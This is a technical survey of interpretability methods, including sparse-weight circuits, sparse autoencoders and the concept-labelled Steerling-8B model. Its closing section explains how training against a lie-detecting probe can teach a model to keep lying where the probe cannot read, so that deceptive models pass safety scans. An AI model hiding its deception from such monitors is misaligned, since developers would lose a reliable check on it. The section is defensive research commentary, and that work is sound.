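Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, measured circuit size by counting nodes instead, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two pronoun tasks. On a task about question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

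For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero weights. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

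### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the model. One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 for similar performance.

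Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The complete model also got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it must have been using the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the circuit that uses the second name, which fails on same-gender sentences.

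Pruning can do this because it chooses which nodes to remove, and removing the right combination can push the model towards an answer. A commenter on the post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit must work whichever of them are ablated.

Drori set discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than mean ablation. Drori faults the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The quotation and bracket circuits are better supported than a typical pruned circuit, because Gao and colleagues spent about a day checking each by hand. The 16-fold figure depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks, so it needs to be measured again with a more faithful method.

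### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single MLP weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those tokens. In a sparse story model, for example, setting one weight to zero mainly changed predictions around words such as "called" and "shouted".

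They then test the rule on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of its effect on the loss, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. In the strictest version of the test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues passed, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. In two dense models, 1.5% and 0.4% passed.

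Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but the descriptions still failed for at least 85% of the sampled nonzero weights. Researchers who work directly with the model's weights don't have to worry that the features are artifacts of an SAE, but they still have to work out what the nodes and weights mean, and short descriptions often aren't enough.

### Bridges to a dense model

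Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, updating only the sparse model and a set of bridges between them. Before each attention or MLP step $i$, an encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's activation $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's activation $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$ converts it back. Three losses supplement the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss:

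$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}(f_i(h_i^d),h_i^s)+\mathrm{NMSE}(g_i(h_i^s),h_i^d)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{s\to d}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

NMSE is a squared error adjusted for scale, and $y^d$ is the dense model's prediction. $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the sparse and dense models from step $i$ onwards. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ trains the bridges to translate accurately. In $\mathcal{L}_{d\to s}$, the dense model runs up to step $i$ and the sparse model finishes, and $\mathcal{L}_{s\to d}$ reverses the order. A four-layer model has eight steps, so there are 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense steps, but these losses cover only mixtures that switch between the models once.

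To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The probability the dense model gave to a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a "return True" line as a "while True" line, had a smaller effect, raising the probability of a colon.

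These results suggest that the dense model has directions for the same properties and that its later layers respond to them. They don't show that the dense model computes those properties with the same circuit. Some success was also likely, because $\mathcal{L}_{s\to d}$ had already trained the decoders to produce activations that lead the dense model to the right prediction. Gao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers two channels they chose by hand.

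Bridges also reintroduce a learned dictionary. As the paper points out, each bridge is effectively an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the researcher again has to trust that a learned translation is accurate.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts the ParityTransformer's training compute at 8 to 14 times that of a dense model.

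Setting weights to zero saves little computation because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Scattered nonzero weights can't be multiplied at the faster rate, and the training method still computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to pretrain an interpretable model "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

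Follow-up work has reduced the compute needed only modestly. Drori's code trains about three times faster than the code OpenAI released, but Drori's sparse models have at most 1.3 million nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses small, less sparse models for its main comparison, with 75% of weights at zero. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes both the compute and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems.

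Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that their circuits also occur in larger dense models. They also propose training bridged models only on narrow, important behaviour such as deception. Using a dense model's own neurons may take less compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents, which would avoid the need to train a separate dictionary or a new model.

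### A small model with known features

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a sparse model to test interpretability methods. They make the MLP's activations sparse and leave its weights dense:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

This is almost the same formula as a TopK SAE, but here it is part of the language model. The main model has 5 layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which at most 8 are active on each token. Korznikov and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, regularly resetting neurons that had almost stopped firing. It predicts text about as well as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per MLP, so the sparse model needs MLPs eight times as wide for similar performance.

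The paper treats the neurons as ground truth in two senses. First, the MLP's output is always exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ for the active neurons. Second, the neurons have readable meanings, which is an empirical claim. In an automated interpretability test of 100 neurons, accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for the dense model of equal loss and 50% for guessing. Neither sense applies to attention, which is still dense.

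Small groups of neurons can reproduce individual predictions, with a median size of 12 neurons across the prompts where the search succeeded. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to preserve 96% of the probability of "mirror", yet removing them still leaves 91%. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same word, so a small circuit that is sufficient for a prediction may leave out much of the computation that supports it.

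### How well SAEs recover the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the outputs of the layer-2 MLP, with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time to match the MLP's neurons. They found the decoder direction most similar to each neuron's output vector, and the average cosine similarity was 0.465. A perfect SAE would score 1, and by a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24.

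The SAE performed this poorly even though its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038. This is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the vectors that produced them. Changing the number of active latents or the SAE design didn't help much, and scores stayed between 0.365 and 0.469. The Matryoshka SAE did worst, despite the design's good results on SAEBench. This is perhaps because its nested dictionaries suit a hierarchy of features better than a flat list of neurons.

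A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, scored 0.709. Korznikov and colleagues argue that having to reproduce the MLP's function rules out many convenient but unfaithful solutions. The transcoder also has the advantage of receiving the input from which the MLP selects neurons, and it makes the selection in the same way, with one matrix followed by TopK. The SAE receives only the sum and has to infer which eight overlapping vectors went into it. The transcoder's lead persisted with other sparsity rules, but all of those versions still read the MLP's input through one matrix. The lead might be smaller on an ordinary dense MLP.

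The paper doesn't test end-to-end SAEs. Training some on this model and comparing their features with the model's neurons would help show whether Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs scored lower on SAEBench because they had learned worse features.

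## Labelled concepts in pretraining: Steerling-8B

With most of the methods so far, researchers train an SAE or a sparse model, look at what activates each latent or neuron, and then try to name it. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead began by listing about 33,000 concepts. It labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8.4 billion parameters, to recognise the concepts while it learned to predict the text.

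*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works and how well it performs. Nearly all the results come from the model's developer, Guide Labs, whose team wrote the paper. Guide Labs released the trained model without its training code, so outsiders can test it but would find it hard to repeat the training experiments.

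### Concept bottleneck models

The design builds on the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. Such a model might identify a bird by first scoring concepts that people have chosen, such as "red wings" or "long beak", and then predicting the species from those scores alone. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the final answer, so every training example needs concept labels. If the last step is linear, a person can read the prediction as a weighted sum of concepts.

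A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything a model needs to write text, so in 2024 Ismail and colleagues added a second channel, for unlabelled concepts, to concept bottleneck models that generate data. Steerling-8B has both channels and a third for whatever the first two leave out.

### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs' labelling system, Atlas, began with 6.6 million documents cut into 44 million chunks of roughly a paragraph each. A language model gave every chunk free-form tags, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, named the rest with a language model and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. Nearly all describe content, but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen others describe demographic references or topics relevant to alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts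 and labelled the full training text, about 11 billion chunks.

These labels are noisy. A language model rated how well they fitted new chunks on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. A rating of 2 means the concept is only weakly or tangentially present, and 3 means it is moderately present.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the concepts and their names with people. They showed nine annotators the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts, without the names. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. The Atlas names therefore fit the words at least as well as human ones do, but these ratings don't show whether the trained model uses a concept as its name suggests.

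### Splitting a prediction into concepts

The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. For each token, the transformer produces a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers, and the module rewrites it as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon,\qquad \hat{k}=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat{u}=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

Here $k_i$ is the value of known concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is its learned direction. The unknown channel $\hat{u}$ works the same way with 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is $h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}$. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active on a token.

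The output layer gives every token $y$ in the vocabulary a score, its logit, by multiplying $\bar{h}$ by a vector $W_y$. Because this step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\hat{k}\cdot W_y+\hat{u}\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, (3, 1), and three concepts are active. The known concept "sea life" has a value of 0.9 and a direction of (2, 1), and the known concept "shipping" has a value of 0.5 and a direction of (0, 2). An unknown concept has a value of 0.5 and a direction of (2, −2). $W_y$ is (2, 1) for the token "whale" and (−1, 3) for "cargo".

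| Part | Vector | Logit of "whale" | Logit of "cargo" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea life | (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Shipping | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Unknown concept | (1, −1) | 1.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The parts add up to exactly the logits that $h$ would give directly. "Sea life" contributes most to the logit of "whale", but probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The unknown concept does the most to make "whale" more likely than "cargo", mainly by lowering the logit of "cargo". Ranking contributions to one token's logit can therefore miss the concept that most favoured that token over another.

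### The four terms of the loss

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. Training hides random tokens in a passage, and the model has to restore them. When it writes, it fills in blocks of 64 tokens, in any order within a block. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_{\text{concept}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{indep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

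with all three weights set to 1 in pretraining. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the hidden tokens, calculated from $\bar{h}$, and it rewards accurate prediction.

The concept loss rewards the model for recognising the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the module first combines a concept's values $k_{c,t}$ at the hidden tokens $t$ into the probability that it appears at least once:

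$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\left[y_c\ln k_c^{\text{chunk}}+(1-y_c)\ln(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of known concepts, and $y_c$ is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if not. When a label is present, one high value anywhere in the chunk is enough to make that concept's term small. For example, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens give a combined probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.784, so the term is 0.24 if the label is present and 1.53 if it is absent.

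The reconstruction loss trains the unknown channel to carry what the labelled concepts leave out, so that little remains for the residual:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{M}}\left\|\hat{u}_t-(h_t-\hat{k}_t^{\text{GT}})\right\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden tokens, and $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the known channel as it would be if every concept's value matched its label.

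The independence loss discourages the unknown channel from repeating the known one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)}\left\|\Psi^\top\Phi\right\|_F^2$$

$\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the known and unknown vectors for all the hidden tokens, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is the width of $h$. The loss is zero when no entry in the known vectors is correlated with any entry in the unknown vectors.

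Gradients from the reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown channel, so the transformer can't lower those losses by shrinking its activations, as it could in Lai and Heimersheim's joint training.

During training, the module also sometimes replaced its predicted known concepts with the correct labels, a technique called teacher forcing. The probability of replacement fell from 1 to 0.5 in pretraining and then to 0 in mid-training, a later stage on 150 billion tokens with more maths and code. Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and ran for about 21 days on 320 A100 processors.

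### The cost in prediction loss

To measure how much the module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of four kinds: an ordinary next-token model, their diffusion model, and each of these with a concept module. For each kind, they tried four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, estimated the lowest loss $L^*$ at each budget $C$, and fitted $L^*=aC^{\alpha}$.

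| Model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The module changes the exponents of the scaling curves, so the gap in loss between models with and without concepts varies with scale. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset and not a penalty that grows with scale. Taken literally, the curves imply that a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce the loss of a next-token model with concepts about 4.5% further than that of one without, and that models with concepts would eventually have the lower loss. The researchers don't believe this. They think the steeper curves partly reflect how much the module hurts the smallest models, where it holds about 89% of the parameters.

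The sweep also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues describe. Their stated budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without concepts, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with them, a factor of about 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest budget in the sweep, and there is no 8-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison. The small models show no sign that concepts hurt performance more as compute grows, which is encouraging, but these results can't establish that the effect stays small at 8 billion parameters.

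A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a good forecast for a model so much larger than those used to fit the curve. It shows that the loss of models with concepts is fairly predictable, but not how much the concepts increase the loss.

The module's share of the parameters falls quickly, to about 4% in Steerling-8B. Most of that is two matrices for the known concepts, each with 33,732 × 4,096 weights, or 276 million in total. In much larger models the share would be below 1% if the list of concepts stayed the same length. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. With the same design and width, a million known concepts would need 8.2 billion weights, about as many as all of Steerling-8B has.

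### Benchmark scores and the choice of peers

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. Madsen and colleagues report that this is within about 10% of the average for six open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those six models average 57.8%, so the relative difference is about 11%.

The last column below leaves out the two maths tests.

| Model | All seven tests | Without maths |
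| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The result depends heavily on which models are in the comparison. LLaMA2 and DeepSeek 7B are the oldest and weakest, and they bring the average down. Steerling-8B beats them only because of its maths scores, and it comes last if the maths tests are excluded. Guide Labs targeted maths in mid-training. Steerling-8B's overall score is 23% lower than that of OLMo 2, the strongest of the six. Madsen and colleagues take some of OLMo 2's scores from the report on its successor, OLMo 3, but leave OLMo 3 out of the table.

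The gap is wider after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B then averages 33.6% on six tests, which is 26% below the 45.4% average of the five models in that comparison.

These comparisons don't isolate how much the concept module lowers performance, because the peer models differ in data, training methods and compute. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same data without the module. Some of the gap is probably unrelated to concepts. For example, Madsen and colleagues found that hiding too many tokens late in pretraining had lowered the model's general knowledge scores, which recovered with mid-training. The benchmarks do show that a model with labelled concepts can perform about as well as older open models of its size, which no earlier experiment of this kind had done.

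### Do the concepts improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability. Concept loss and independence loss are the training terms calculated on new text. Concept contribution is the share of a logit's size that comes from the known and unknown channels instead of the residual:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y|+|\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y|+|\hat{u}\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

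For known concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens that its direction promotes most.

| Measure | Better | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
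| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

In the small models, more compute improved all four measures, with or without diffusion. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size, and alignment mainly with more training text. The improvement with scale is the paper's most interesting claim, since one might expect larger models to be harder to understand.

The trends are real but noisy, and they are unreliable for forecasting. Curves based on compute alone explain 49 to 75% of the variation and predicted an independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling-8B after mid-training. A second set of curves, which treat model size and training text separately and fit the diffusion models considerably better, predicted 0.62. The actual loss was 1.55, which is better than the first forecast but means that the known and unknown channels overlap much more than the second forecast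 predicted.

A concept loss of 0.002 is also less informative than it seems, because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, almost all of them absent from any given chunk. In Madsen and colleagues' test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. If that is typical, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. The rounded figure therefore can't show whether Steerling-8B recognises concepts well. The share of labels it finds would be a better measure.

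Concept contribution counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a score of 0.876 could come mostly from the unknown channel. Contributions that cancel each other also raise the score. For example, if the known channel adds 10 to a logit, the unknown channel subtracts 9.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the score is 0.975, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 1.

Alignment is the best evidence that the names are meaningful, because no term in the pretraining loss specifies which words a concept should promote. Mid-training adds such a term, but the score was already 3.73 before then. The rating falls between "partially" and "mostly" matching. It measures a concept's effect on the output, not whether the concept becomes active on the right text.

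### What the exact split guarantees

If someone sets "sea life" to zero in the last step of the example and keeps everything else fixed, including the residual, the logit of "whale" falls by exactly 4.5. If the module instead recalculated the residual as $h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}$, the residual would make up the missing 4.5 and the logit would stay at 7.

With the residual included, $\bar{h}$ always equals $h$, as Madsen and colleagues state in an appendix, so removing the concept module after training would not change the model's predictions. The module influences the model through training, where the concept loss shapes $h$ and dropout randomly removes some of the residual. Unlike a sparse bottleneck, it doesn't stop any information from reaching the output. This is a weakness in calling the module a bottleneck, or in saying, as Guide Labs has, that it forces every prediction through human-interpretable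 concepts.

Exactness is also easy to achieve. We could take any set of directions, even random ones, subtract their sum from $h$, call the rest a residual, and split every logit exactly. An ordinary SAE trained on the last layer of a finished model also gives an exact split if we count its reconstruction error as a part. Steerling-8B's advantage has to come from how small its residual is and how meaningful its concepts are, both of which have to be measured.

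Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but prediction loss got much worse, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. They kept the residual. Without it, the design therefore performs substantially worse, at least at that size. The evidence of only a small loss in performance applies only to the version with the residual, which lets information bypass the concepts.

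The split also doesn't explain how the 32 transformer layers before the module produced each concept's value. "Sea life" might be active because of the word "harpoon", an earlier paragraph, or a misleading association in the training data, and the contributions in the table would be the same. The answer could also be determined in the early layers, with the matching concepts activated only at the end. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable. A LessWrong post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that the model could look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the last step, by construction, but the concern still applies to anything determined earlier.

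The company's own steering tests suggest that the earlier layers don't automatically respond to the concepts. To steer the model, Madsen and colleagues add a concept's direction to the activations in several layers before the module. After pretraining, about a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Training the model on steered examples during mid-training, so that it learned to respond to directions it supposedly used already, raised the steering score to 1.15.

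### Leakage

The table can show a concept's contribution exactly even when the concept's value carries information beyond its label, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to a logit would be correct, but someone who read "sports" in the explanation would not learn that gender had affected the prediction.

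The concept loss does little to prevent this. Suppose a chunk has the label "sports" and the concept has a value of 0.95 on one token. The label's term in the loss is then at most 0.05, or about 0.0000015 after dividing by the 33,732 concepts. On every other token in the chunk, the value can be anywhere between 0 and 1 with almost no penalty, so training to reduce the prediction loss can make it encode something else.

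Teacher forcing works against leakage, because the output layer can't rely on information hidden in a concept's value if the correct label often replaces that value. When the researchers reduced teacher forcing to zero while pretraining smaller models, alignment stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when they kept it at 0.5. The models predicted text equally well in both cases, so a model can predict well even when its concepts have drifted away from their names. In Steerling-8B, alignment held up when teacher forcing ended in mid-training, so the concepts' directions probably didn't drift much at that stage. Alignment doesn't measure the concepts' values, which may have drifted.

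Information about known concepts can also end up in the unknown channel, and the reconstruction loss may encourage this. Its target subtracts every concept on the chunk's list from $h$ at every token, because the labels don't specify which tokens express each concept. In a chunk about whales, the unknown channel at the word "the" is trained to match $h$ minus the whole "whales" direction, even if the known channel correctly gives "whales" a value of zero there. The unknown channel then has to carry a negative copy of the "whales" direction, which is the kind of overlap that the independence loss should prevent.

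The independence loss is the closest thing to a leakage measurement in the paper. It stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the last third as teacher forcing declined and more tokens were masked. A revised loss reduced it by 19% in mid-training, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.863, the highest value in the table. The instruction-tuned model, which is the one people would normally use, therefore has the least separation between its known and unknown channels.

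Even a value of zero wouldn't rule out leakage, because the measure detects only linear relationships. If a known value is 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and an unknown value is 1, 0 or 1 respectively, their covariance is zero, yet the known value is 0.5 exactly when the unknown one is 0. The measure also only compares the two channels, so it can't detect gender hidden in "sports". Madsen and colleagues report no direct test for that kind of leakage.

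About three-quarters of the model's concepts are in the unknown channel, and some of them can be interpreted. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unlabelled concepts for British spelling, typographic errors, broken Unicode and the word "you" in six languages. But researchers have to examine and name these concepts after training, as they already do with SAE latents.

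There has been little outside evaluation so far. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tests Steerling-8B alongside Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model, and concludes in its full title that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors. It edits Steerling-8B by replacing the values of known concepts, which tests the module more directly than adding directions in earlier layers. However, it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, and Guide Labs classifies only about 8% of them that way. A failure to correct medical errors could partly reflect how few of the concepts concern medicine. Such a failure also wouldn't show whether the values had leaked, because a concept that matches its label exactly may still be the wrong one to change.

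## The dispute over training on interpretability measures

Guide Labs judges Steerling-8B's interpretability partly by its concept loss and independence loss, which it also trained the model to minimize. Low values show that training reduced these losses, but they are weaker evidence that people can understand the model. The worry is Goodhart's law, which Braun and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In early 2026, this concern was central to a public argument over whether anyone should use interpretability tools to train language models.

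### How a measure stops working

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose a probe reliably detects lies in a model that wasn't trained on the probe's output. It works because it reads the signal that leads the model to lie. If a developer then adds the probe's output to the training loss, the optimiser changes the weights in whatever way reduces the total loss. Some of those changes make the model more honest, but others move the signal to where the probe doesn't read it.

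Suppose the activation has two numbers. The probe reads only the first, but the model's tendency to lie depends on their sum.

| Activation | Probe's reading | Tendency to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0), before training | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

Penalizing the reading of a lie-detecting probe during training pushes the lying it detects towards zero. If nothing in training rewards lying, the model becomes honest. But if lies also earn a reward, perhaps because human raters prefer flattery, the model learns to lie in ways the probe misses. It then lies as much as before, while the probe reads zero.

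Training on a measure doesn't always make it unreliable. The outcome depends on whether evading the measure hurts performance less than improving the thing it measures. A developer who watches only the probe can't tell which the model has done.

### What the training changes

In end-to-end SAE training, the language model is frozen, so only the SAE can change to improve the score. The SAE's latents may be misleading, but a researcher who distrusts them can discard the SAE and study the unchanged model with another method.

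That option disappears when training changes the model to make it more readable. The model's score may improve without the model becoming easier to understand, for example because features move into small activations, as seems to have happened in the SoLU models, or because all activations shrink. The loss affects everything the model represents, so the features that fit the measure badly are the most likely to become hard to detect. Some of these could be dangerous, although the loss doesn't specifically target dangerous features.

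Rewarding or penalising a particular behaviour through internal features does single that behaviour out. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe fires, the training pressure falls on the property the developer most wants to detect. A probe that stops working could also do more harm than a poor SAE, because people may rely on the probe to decide whether the model is safe to release.

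### Explained performance as the goal

Braun and colleagues raise Goodhart's law as an objection to their own method, since they train SAEs on nearly the same quantity that researchers use to evaluate them. They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

This reply works best for a frozen model, because the original predictions can't change and a lower KL divergence always means a closer match to them. But explained performance can't be the only goal, because an SAE that passed every activation through unchanged would score perfectly and explain nothing. The sparsity penalty prevents this, but sparsity is only a proxy for simplicity, so training can also lower the penalty without making the explanation simpler.

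Braun and colleagues' own results also show the limits of the reply. The KL-only SAE preserved the network's predictions but not its later activations. Their downstream term is meant to prevent this, so they don't treat matching predictions as sufficient either. They also define a feature's importance by the network's behaviour on its training distribution, which leaves out its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

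### Whether explanations have to be trained for

Madsen and colleagues argue that the real mistake is to leave interpretability out of training. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it gives a model no reason to have the structures that post-hoc methods look for. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

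$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in token $y$'s logit, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change the explanation implies, and $\xi$ is the error tolerance. Validity means training has prepared the model for the altered state the intervention creates.

To estimate how much the word "not" contributed to a prediction, a researcher can blank it out and run the model again. An ordinary model has never seen blanks in training, so part of the change in its prediction may come from the unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B learned from text with hidden tokens, so the change is a better measure of the word's contribution. This is an advantage of training for an explanation, and it would be hard to add later without changing the model.

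Post-hoc explanations may still be reliable. Madsen and colleagues accept that each post-hoc method can succeed in principle, but object that none comes with a guarantee. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script latent through ordinary SAE training, and deleting it changed the model's predictions as its description implied.

Training doesn't guarantee inherent interpretability either. Madsen and colleagues' definition also requires the explained variables to take part in the computation, account for enough of the prediction and have accurate descriptions. The model's design can ensure that the variables take part. But no term in Steerling-8B's loss measures whether a description is complete, and concept leakage violates the requirement for accurate descriptions.

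They also argue that two equally accurate models can work differently inside, so a post-hoc explanation may depend on which model a training run produced. Steerling's fixed list of concepts gives every run the same vocabulary. But the concept "sports" could still carry different hidden information in each run, and the shared name would make the difference harder to notice.

### Keeping interpretability as an independent test

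The main argument against training on interpretability tools is that developers may need them to test the finished model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the long-term goal as a "brain scan" that would probably detect tendencies such as lying or power-seeking. He compares its use to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a treatment and scanning again.

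Suppose half of 100 candidate models are deceptive, and the scan catches 90% of those and clears all the honest ones. Of the 55 models that pass, 5 are deceptive. If training against the scan reduces its catch rate to 20% without making any model more honest, 90 models pass and 40 of them are deceptive. The deceptive share of passing models has risen from about 9% to 44%, even though the higher pass rate looks like progress.

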